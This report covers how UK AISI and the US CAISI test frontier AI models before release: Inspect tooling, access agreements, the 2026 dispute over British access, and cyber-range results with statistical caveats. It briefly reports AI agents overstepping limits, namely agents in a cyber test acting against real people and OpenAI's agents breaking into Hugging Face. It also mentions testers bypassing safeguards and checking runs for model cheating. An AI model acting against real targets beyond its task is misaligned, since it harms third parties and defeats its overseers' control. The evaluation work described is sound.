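Tests also need more computing than they used to. In 2026 the institute reported that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent could use changed its measured ability. A tester who allows too little computing could therefore underestimate a model. The institute has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough, so that testers can use their computing where it adds the most information.

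### Inspect and the engineering playbook

Inspect is the software that runs many of UK AISI's tests. J.J. Allaire created it, and the institute made it open-source in May 2024. A test in Inspect, called a task, has three main parts. The dataset contains the problems, each usually with a target, such as the correct answer. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The scorer compares the answer with the target.

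Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find a password hidden on a computer. The dataset contains the instruction "find the password" and a target, the password, which the model does not see. The solver gives the model access to an isolated computer, runs each command the model writes, and returns the output so that the model can decide what to try next. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the password. If the testers run the task ten times and the model succeeds in seven, its success rate is 70%.

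Keeping the parts separate lets testers change one without touching the others. They can compare two models on the same task, or change the solver to give a model better tools and see how much its score improves. When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, the scorer can use a second model to grade the response against written criteria. This saves experts' time, but the second model can make mistakes, so people still need to check a sample of its grades.

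Inspect also records what happened in each run. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a final score cannot show whether it failed because the problem was too hard or because a tool broke. UK AISI has released two more tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, for examining these records.

Running such tests at scale takes a lot of supporting infrastructure, which every serious testing team used to build for itself. In June 2026 the institute published a guide to its own infrastructure, described in the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The playbook has five layers:

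- **Evaluate:** the framework for writing and running tests, built around Inspect.
- **Isolate:** ways to contain a model's actions, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- **Connect:** a system between researchers and the companies whose models they use, which records requests and controls costs.
- **Run:** the machines, data and computing that researchers use every day.
- **Scale:** the means to run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

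Users can take one layer or copy the whole design. A small institute that does either could spend more of its budget on specialists and less on rebuilding existing software.

Sharing also brings UK AISI work it doesn't have to pay for. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, the London evaluator, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, saying Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code in return. These examples come from the institute's own announcement, but replacing an in-house system takes a lot of work, so Apollo's decision is fairly good evidence that Inspect is useful.

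Shared tools still need paid staff to maintain them. *Inspect Evals* depends on outside contributions, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes technical, methodological and community coordination problems in running the collection. A contributed test can contain errors, and someone has to find them before other people rely on its scores. Because Inspect is widely used, a fault in it could affect results at UK AISI, METR and Apollo at the same time, and their agreement could make a wrong result look more reliable than it was.

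## Getting access to a model before release

Developers can refuse to share an unreleased model, so the British and American institutes have to negotiate for access, and the terms limit what their tests can show. In September 2026, UK AISI did not have access to at least one important Anthropic model, and the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold others.

### The terms of access

If a developer is still training a model when the tests begin, the institute gets an early version, called a checkpoint. If the checkpoint can already help with a dangerous task, the developer has a useful warning. If it can't, the final model still might, because further training may have improved it. Testers can reduce this risk by repeating some tests on the final version. They also need to keep access to the version they tested after the developer replaces it. Otherwise nobody can independently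 repeat the tests, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

The two sides also have to decide whether to test the model alone or an agent built on it, with tools, passwords and internet access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises this question about any future British law. A customer's agent may be able to do things that the model could not do alone, so testing only the model can understate the risk.

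Some outside testers get no access to a model before release, while others get more than 20 working days, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests. With more time, testers can fix faulty tests, rerun them and design new ones for abilities they didn't expect. If a short test finds no problems, that may only mean the testers ran out of time. Developers have reasons to resist long tests, which take up staff time and can delay a release.

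Whether the safeguards should be on or off depends on what testers want to learn. Suppose a model with its safeguards on refuses to answer 100 questions about making a toxin. Testers learn only that those 100 requests failed. With the safeguards off, they can find out whether the model knows the answers. If it does, the public's protection against that toxin depends heavily on the safeguards, which matter much less if the model doesn't know them.

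A model with its safeguards "off" may still refuse requests, because switching off the filters around it does not remove the refusals it learned in training. To remove those too, the developer has to supply a "helpful-only" version, which tries to answer everything. An institute that wants to test both the model's ability and its safeguards therefore needs at least two versions, one with safeguards and one without. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps the institute test them.

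#### Internal detail

Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model itself into three kinds. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

Grey-box access lets testers see a model's log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. If a tester with only black-box access asks 20 times, there is a 67% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The tester would need to ask about 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the tester could read the 2% from a single request. This works less well for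 long answers, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways.

White-box access lets testers check whether a little further training brings out an ability that prompting missed, which makes a finding that the model lacks that ability more convincing. If the developer also shares what it has tested and how, testers can look for gaps and better judge its claims.

Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels:

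| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The levels give both sides a shared vocabulary, but choosing one requires estimating the model's abilities before anyone has tested it. A developer that wrongly expects a small improvement might offer AL1, and the testers could then miss the evidence showing that they needed AL3.

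Deeper access also carries risks for the developer, because testers could leak its trade secrets or work out details of the model's design from log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and records of everything a tester opens. They also describe systems that let testers use some grey-box and white-box methods without receiving the model's parameters.

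Under recent agreements with OpenAI, four private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) can receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data when their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI was under political pressure after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so its willingness to give this access may not last. Still, it is harder for a developer to argue that such access is too dangerous for a government institute when a competitor gives it to private firms.

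#### Location and publication

Testers normally connect to a closed model on the developer's servers. This protects the model from theft, but the developer may be able to see the test questions. That is a problem if the questions contain secrets about weapons or could end up in a later model's training data. Testing in a classified setting lets an institute use secret intelligence, but most outside researchers cannot check the work.

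Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let developers and testers keep their secrets from each other. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before testers can rely on them at scale.

The last term covers who owns the results and who may publish them. An agreement could let the institute publish freely, give the developer time to comment first, or require the developer's consent. Suppose an institute runs ten tests and one goes badly. If the developer can veto publication, the public may see only the nine good results and have no way to know that one is missing. An institute that can't publish may still warn ministers and help the developer fix the problem, but the public has to trust the institute's judgment without seeing the evidence.

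### The American and British agreements

The US institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements covered access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, says the earlier agreements now reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing". The voluntary agreements therefore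 survived a change of president, though a government that can renegotiate them so easily could also narrow them.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that developers cooperated, but weaker evidence about the depth of the testing, because the total doesn't show how long each evaluation took or how much access the testers had. The public has seen little of the work on unreleased models. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing some of its findings.

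UK AISI's agreements are also voluntary. In 2024 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute could not get some models before release, despite the promises companies had made at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. Access seems to have improved since. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute already had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek reported. He did not list Microsoft or xAI, which had both agreed to American testing two months earlier, but that does not prove either had refused British testing.

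### The executive order and the voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to set up a second route for early access to models. The order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

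The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a process with four main steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks and other advanced cyber work.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
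3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government could have a model well before the public does. Thirty days is about 21 or 22 working days, much longer than the few days outside testers often get. But the period is "up to" 30 days, so it could be much shorter.

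The order explicitly does not authorise requiring a licence or government clearance before release. It also covers a narrower range of dangers than CAISI's work. For example, it would not cover a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon but ordinary at hacking. The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, while NIST is only consulted. The order therefore gives intelligence and security officials more say over early access than it gives the government's AI safety institute.

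The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported in September that the text was still unpublished. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how much internal detail developers have to provide or who may publish the results.

The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

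The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role. The agency's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The article suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already work with classified material and do not depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on government sponsors, so they would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

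The article also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The order presents the partners mainly as a way to protect critical infrastructure and does not mention foreign testing bodies. An institute such as UK AISI therefore could not tell from the order whether it might qualify or, if it did, when it would get a model.

### How UK AISI lost access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave access only to approved partners, which did not include UK AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

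In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to certain US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad.

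Neither statement gives a full explanation. The Financial Times, citing British officials, suggested a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. But Anthropic's reference to working with the US government suggests American officials also had some influence over who could use the model.

The evidence for a wider restriction comes mainly from unnamed officials. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and neither company would comment. Matching accounts from officials in two governments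 make the report fairly credible, but neither government had publicly confirmed it.

A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to review the models first to make sure its own systems were secure. If that is right, the White House was asking Britain to wait and did not intend to exclude it permanently. But the difference could be small in practice, because if a developer releases a model as soon as the American tests end, British testers have no time to find problems before the public gets it.

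Some later reports claimed more than this evidence supports. Politico had described a request to two companies about one institute, but Infosecurity Magazine stated as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US.

However, a company might treat such a request as close to an order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Bloomberg also reported that the government had earlier blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

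### The return of access

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day, Narayan publicly confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. He did not name all the models, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

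Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence of whether the dispute was over, because Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. UK AISI's cyber range test of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which TRT Haber reported in December, is better evidence. OpenAI was therefore sharing at least one unreleased model with the institute again. The test doesn't establish whether Anthropic was doing the same, or whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

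Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement would be. Britain has no major developer of its own, so it would have few ways to replace access if an American company or the American government withdrew it.

### Legal duties and agreements between allies

A British law could require developers to provide access. In an earlier response to a parliamentary committee, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a planned bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. By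 July 2026 ministers had not introduced mandatory testing, though Narayan declined to rule it out.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British law. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and wants a system reassessed when its abilities or safeguards change materially. Reassessment would help when evaluators have tested only an early checkpoint.

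The MPs would keep UK AISI separate from a new regulator. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks were acceptable, and the regulator could delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This separation may make developers more open with the institute's technical staff, who could not punish them, although developers would know that the staff's findings could reach the regulator.

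However, a British access law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had offered the model only to American organisations, so a duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could impose a broader duty on any developer doing business in the country. If the US government objected, the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments or leave the British market.

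The European Union already has the legal power to require access to models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can request access through a technical connection or other means, including source code, appoint independent experts to help, and fine companies that refuse.

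The EU's power is mainly for investigation. The AI Office can use it when a company's documents do not show whether the company has complied with the law, or when it needs to look into serious risks across the EU. The power does not provide for routine testing of every model before release, and it would probably have been little help with a model available only in the United States.

For outside testing more generally, the EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a developer could describe either black-box access or full access to a model's internals as appropriate, so the law can get testers access without ensuring that they can learn much from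 it.

Some American lawmakers also want mandatory tests. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released if the agency has too few staff to finish its review in time.

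Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The bill would do much more for American testers than for those in allied countries. A mandatory review of up to 60 days could make foreign institutes wait longer if the US insisted on finishing first.

An agreement between allies would deal more directly with what reportedly happened in September. The US and UK could promise that both institutes would get access at the same time, or that the second would get it within a fixed number of days of the first starting. They could also divide up the tests and share the results, which would save the developer's time. The weakness for Britain is that an American administration could abandon the agreement when it was most needed, and might do so quickly if the president believed that a model threatened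 national security.

British politicians are also pursuing a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, with independent experts assessing how well companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The committee of MPs wants model access on the agenda too. A G20 agreement could include both the US and China, but its terms would probably be looser than those that two close allies could negotiate.

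These remedies would work best together, because a legal duty would help when a developer is unwilling, and an agreement between governments would help when the developer is willing but its own government objects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that UK AISI's way of working, built around early access, had been under threat. The British government was still relying on voluntary access and diplomacy at the end of that month.

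### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), an institute can download them and start testing without negotiating over time, location or access to the model's internals. Testers can inspect those internals, train the model further and try to remove its safeguards, as an attacker could. They may still need the developer's permission to test the model before release, when only the developer has the weights and can still decide not to publish them.

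The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows what institutes can do without a long-standing partnership with the developer. UK AISI had said it intended to test the model once the weights were public (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). But the two institutes published preliminary results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model became available and four days before the weights were due.

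The testers ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so the assessment was not a full test of downloaded weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. That release made more thorough testing possible.

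One test, ExploitBench, measured whether a model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests the month before. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 tasks. The best models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

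The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave each model initial access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |
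| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had managed six and seven. With so few attempts, a standard statistical calculation shows that one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from less than 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. The network had no human defenders and contained a route deliberately left open to attackers, so even a complete attack shows a danger mainly to small, poorly defended companies.

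The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They tested the American closed models with the developers' system-level safeguards disabled, an option ordinary customers do not have. The comparison is therefore useful for judging the models' ability, but not which publicly available model is easier to misuse. A weaker model that attempts every attack could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

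Testing open-weight models only partly substitutes for early access to closed ones. According to UK AISI figures that Clark quotes, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open-weight models would probably have learned several months late that models had reached this level.

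## Testing what a model can do and how it behaves

An institute may have an unreleased model for only a few days, so its staff prepare as much as they can before it arrives. UK AISI designs and reviews its experiments in advance and drafts the report, including the kinds of claim the results might support. Only the final prompts and settings have to wait, because staff adjust them to the model. This is similar to preregistering a scientific study. It gives outside advisers time to criticise the design and makes it harder for testers to look at the results and then pick the measure that suits them.

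### From a path to harm to a score

A test of dangerous ability starts with risk modelling, in which testers work out the steps that could lead to harm. Suppose they worry that a criminal with little training will steal a company's customer records. The criminal would have to survey the company's network, find a flaw, steal a password, move from one machine to the next and copy the records out. For each step, testers ask whether a model could remove an obstacle that stops such criminals today.

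Testers then choose tasks that represent these steps. Some steps are too dangerous to test directly, so testers substitute a safer task, such as growing a harmless microbe instead of a deadly one. Experts have to check that success with the substitute predicts success with the dangerous version. Testers also need tasks from across the whole path. UK AISI has found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a model that is poor at finding flaws might still be good at stealing passwords. If the danger comes from beginners, testers should word the questions as a beginner would, and can take them from recorded conversations between beginners and chatbots.

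Testers need something to compare a model's score with, so they ask people to attempt the same tasks and run older models on them. Whether the people should be experts or beginners depends on how the harm would happen. Testers also have to decide how long people get, whether they can use the internet and how to make sure they try. A model that beats unmotivated volunteers with no internet access may still be no better than the people a criminal gang could hire. Comparing the model with older ones shows whether it adds to what attackers can already get, but only if testers put similar effort into getting good results from each. Ideally, testers decide before they start what score would be worrying. In 2024 UK AISI was still working towards such thresholds.

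Testers then move on to elicitation, in which they can reword the prompts, change settings such as how random the answers are, train the model further, get round its safeguards, or give it software tools. Tools can reverse the conclusion of a test. In 2024 the American institute, then called US AISI, gave an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the model did significantly worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When staff gave it software for analysing sequences, it did better than the experts.

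Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers improve their prompts on the same 50 tasks they later use for the score, the prompts may suit only those tasks. UK AISI avoids this by developing its elicitation methods on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

Tasks with a single right answer are easy to score, but open-ended questions reveal more about what a model knows. Experts write the marking criteria for these questions, and a second model can apply them. Partial credit helps testers see progress between models. If only complete attacks counted, a model that completes 5 steps of a 32-step attack and a successor that completes 25 would both score zero, and the testers would have no warning of what the next model might do.

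Finally, the testers read the records of individual runs to look for broken tools, errors in marking, and signs that the model cheated.

### Questions, agent tasks, experts and volunteers

Question sets are the quickest kind of test, and an institute can cover many subjects with them in a few days. They show what a model knows, but attackers normally use models in other ways. UK AISI therefore does not draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and uses them partly to decide where to look more closely.

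In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to work out the steps itself. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, where the agent must find something hidden on a target computer, such as a password. Agent tasks are closer to a real attack than questions are. They are also more dangerous to run, as UK AISI learned in 2026 when agents in a cyber test took action against real people and organisations.

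Experts can follow up an odd answer, so they can find things that the other two methods would miss. UK AISI's experts may take a scenario with fixed steps, such as a particular crime, and see how much the model helps with each step. Or they may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can help them get. Both approaches take a lot of expert time, so staff usually test each scenario only once. One expert's success shows that the model can help, but not how often it would.

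Studies with volunteers measure uplift directly. Suppose 50 people try a harmless laboratory task using internet search, and another 50 use search and the model. If 10 in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the success rates are 20% and 40%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. The choice of people matters as much as the choice of task, because experts who do not need help might show no uplift.

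Volunteer studies are slow and hard to design, so no institute could run one for every danger. But a single study can help testers interpret the results of quicker tests. If a model that scores 70% on a set of biology questions substantially helps volunteers, testers have a reason to worry when another model scores 75%.

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks, looked for faults and adjusted the prompts and software. They then ran the full tests and gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. They still found a few bugs at the end.

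The scores were modest. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 13 of 40 public cyber security challenges (32.5%), while the best older model solved 14 (35%). On UK AISI's own set, the new model solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, compared with 29% for the best older model.

US AISI and UK AISI then tested OpenAI's o1 for cyber, biological and software development ability. They again shared their findings with the developer before release, and this time they could compare the model with both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two exercises showed that institutes in different countries could test the same unreleased model and publish a detailed account of their methods, though UK AISI withheld its biological findings on Claude.

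### UK AISI's three tiers

In October 2024 UK AISI described three tiers of testing, from quick automated checks to long studies by experts:

| Tier | Main work | When to use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many areas | To spot possible problems quickly | A few days to run; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2. Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack methods, some expert probing | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase over earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
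| 3. Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes a volunteer study | After a large jump in ability or a worrying Tier 2 result | Several weeks |

Tiered testing saves experts' time for the models that seem to need it. Its main weakness is that nobody has a reason to start Tier 2 if the automated tests in Tier 1 miss a dangerous ability. UK AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how well results from one tier predicted results from the next.

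In 2024, UK AISI called the tiers a pilot and an "ideal end state", so they were as much an aim as a routine. No title in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's list of its posts up to 26 October 2026, mentions a replacement. It still makes sense to start with light tests and follow up on surprising results, but the details look dated. Some automated tests now take a lot of compute, since one attempt at a simulated cyber attack may use up to 100 million tokens. New frontier models also beat earlier ones so often that most might qualify for Tier 2, in which case Tier 1 would no longer save experts much time.

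### What fits into ten working days

Suppose an institute gets a model ten working days before release and has all its tests ready. Using the 2024 durations, it might plan the time like this:

| Working day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Connect to the model, run practice tasks and fix faults |
| 2–3 | Run the full automated tests (Tier 1) |
| 4–8 | Investigate the most worrying result by hand (Tier 2) |
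| 9 | Check the results |
| 10 | Report to the developer |

The plan works only if Tier 2 takes one week, the shortest time in UK AISI's estimate, and it leaves no time for Tier 3. If Tier 2 takes two weeks, the total is 3 + 10 + 2 = 15 working days. If Tier 1 gives worrying results in both biology and cyber security, the institute needs two teams or has to choose which area to test in Tier 2.

Even a testing plan that fits the available time may produce results too late for the developer to use, because a report on day 10 leaves no time to fix anything. Testers should therefore report serious findings as soon as they confirm them. UK AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. That would give testers more time, but they would have to show that the two models were similar enough.

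Suppose Tier 1 shows a jump in biology ability and no change in cyber security, and the institute spends its five Tier 2 days on biology. It could report that the model answered more biology questions than any earlier model and that experts got useful help with certain steps. It could not say how much the model would help a beginner, because it had no time for a volunteer study. On cyber security, it could say that quick automated tests showed no increase in ability, but not that the model lacked dangerous abilities.

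US AISI and UK AISI said their test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not establish that the model was safe to release. They warned that users would probably find better ways to use the model and get past its safeguards than the testers had found in a limited time.

### The cyber tests of 2026

By 2026, many of the older cyber tests were too easy for the strongest models. UK AISI tests individual hacking skills with separate challenges at four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert challenges 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

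A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so UK AISI built The Last Ones, the simulated company network that it and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. A model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates. The steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can measure how far a model gets even when its attack fails.

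Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It got through an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Mythos Preview could not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which deals with the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the industrial ones.

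Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished the Cooling Tower range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The change between the two versions of Mythos Preview is a good reason to retest a model when its developer updates it, even if the name stays the same.

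As in the later Kimi K3 test, the models faced no active defenders. They also were not penalized for setting off alerts that would prompt a security team to respond, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### How much ten attempts can show

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete if testers could run the same test a very large number of times. With only ten attempts, luck can move the observed rate a long way from the true one. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard method that works fairly well for small numbers, gives a range of plausible true rates. Let *p* be the share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96:

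- Centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- Half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for 6 in 10 gives 31% to 83%.

| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
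| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The newer Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks, but this alone is weak evidence that it was better at this test. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. Testers would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version could not.

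GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview had the same score, but that doesn't show they were equally capable. A model with a true success rate of 20% and one with a rate of 50% could both easily succeed in three out of ten attempts.

For some decisions, the uncertainty matters much less. A single complete attack shows that a model can carry one out. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and even if the true success rate were only 11%, ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). This assumes that nobody notices the failures, which is plausible for a small company without a security team but much less so for a bank. A government deciding whether to warn small companies could therefore act on 3 successes in 10 without waiting for a more precise figure.

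The interval also reflects only chance variation between attempts on this one network. More attempts would not show how the model would perform on a different network. Testing that requires more ranges, and UK AISI had only two at the time.

### The trend in task length

UK AISI has many more of the narrower challenges, and it uses them to compare models over time. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each one, then calculates the length of task that a model completes with 80% reliability, which is called the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

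In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply task length by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI did not know whether these two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

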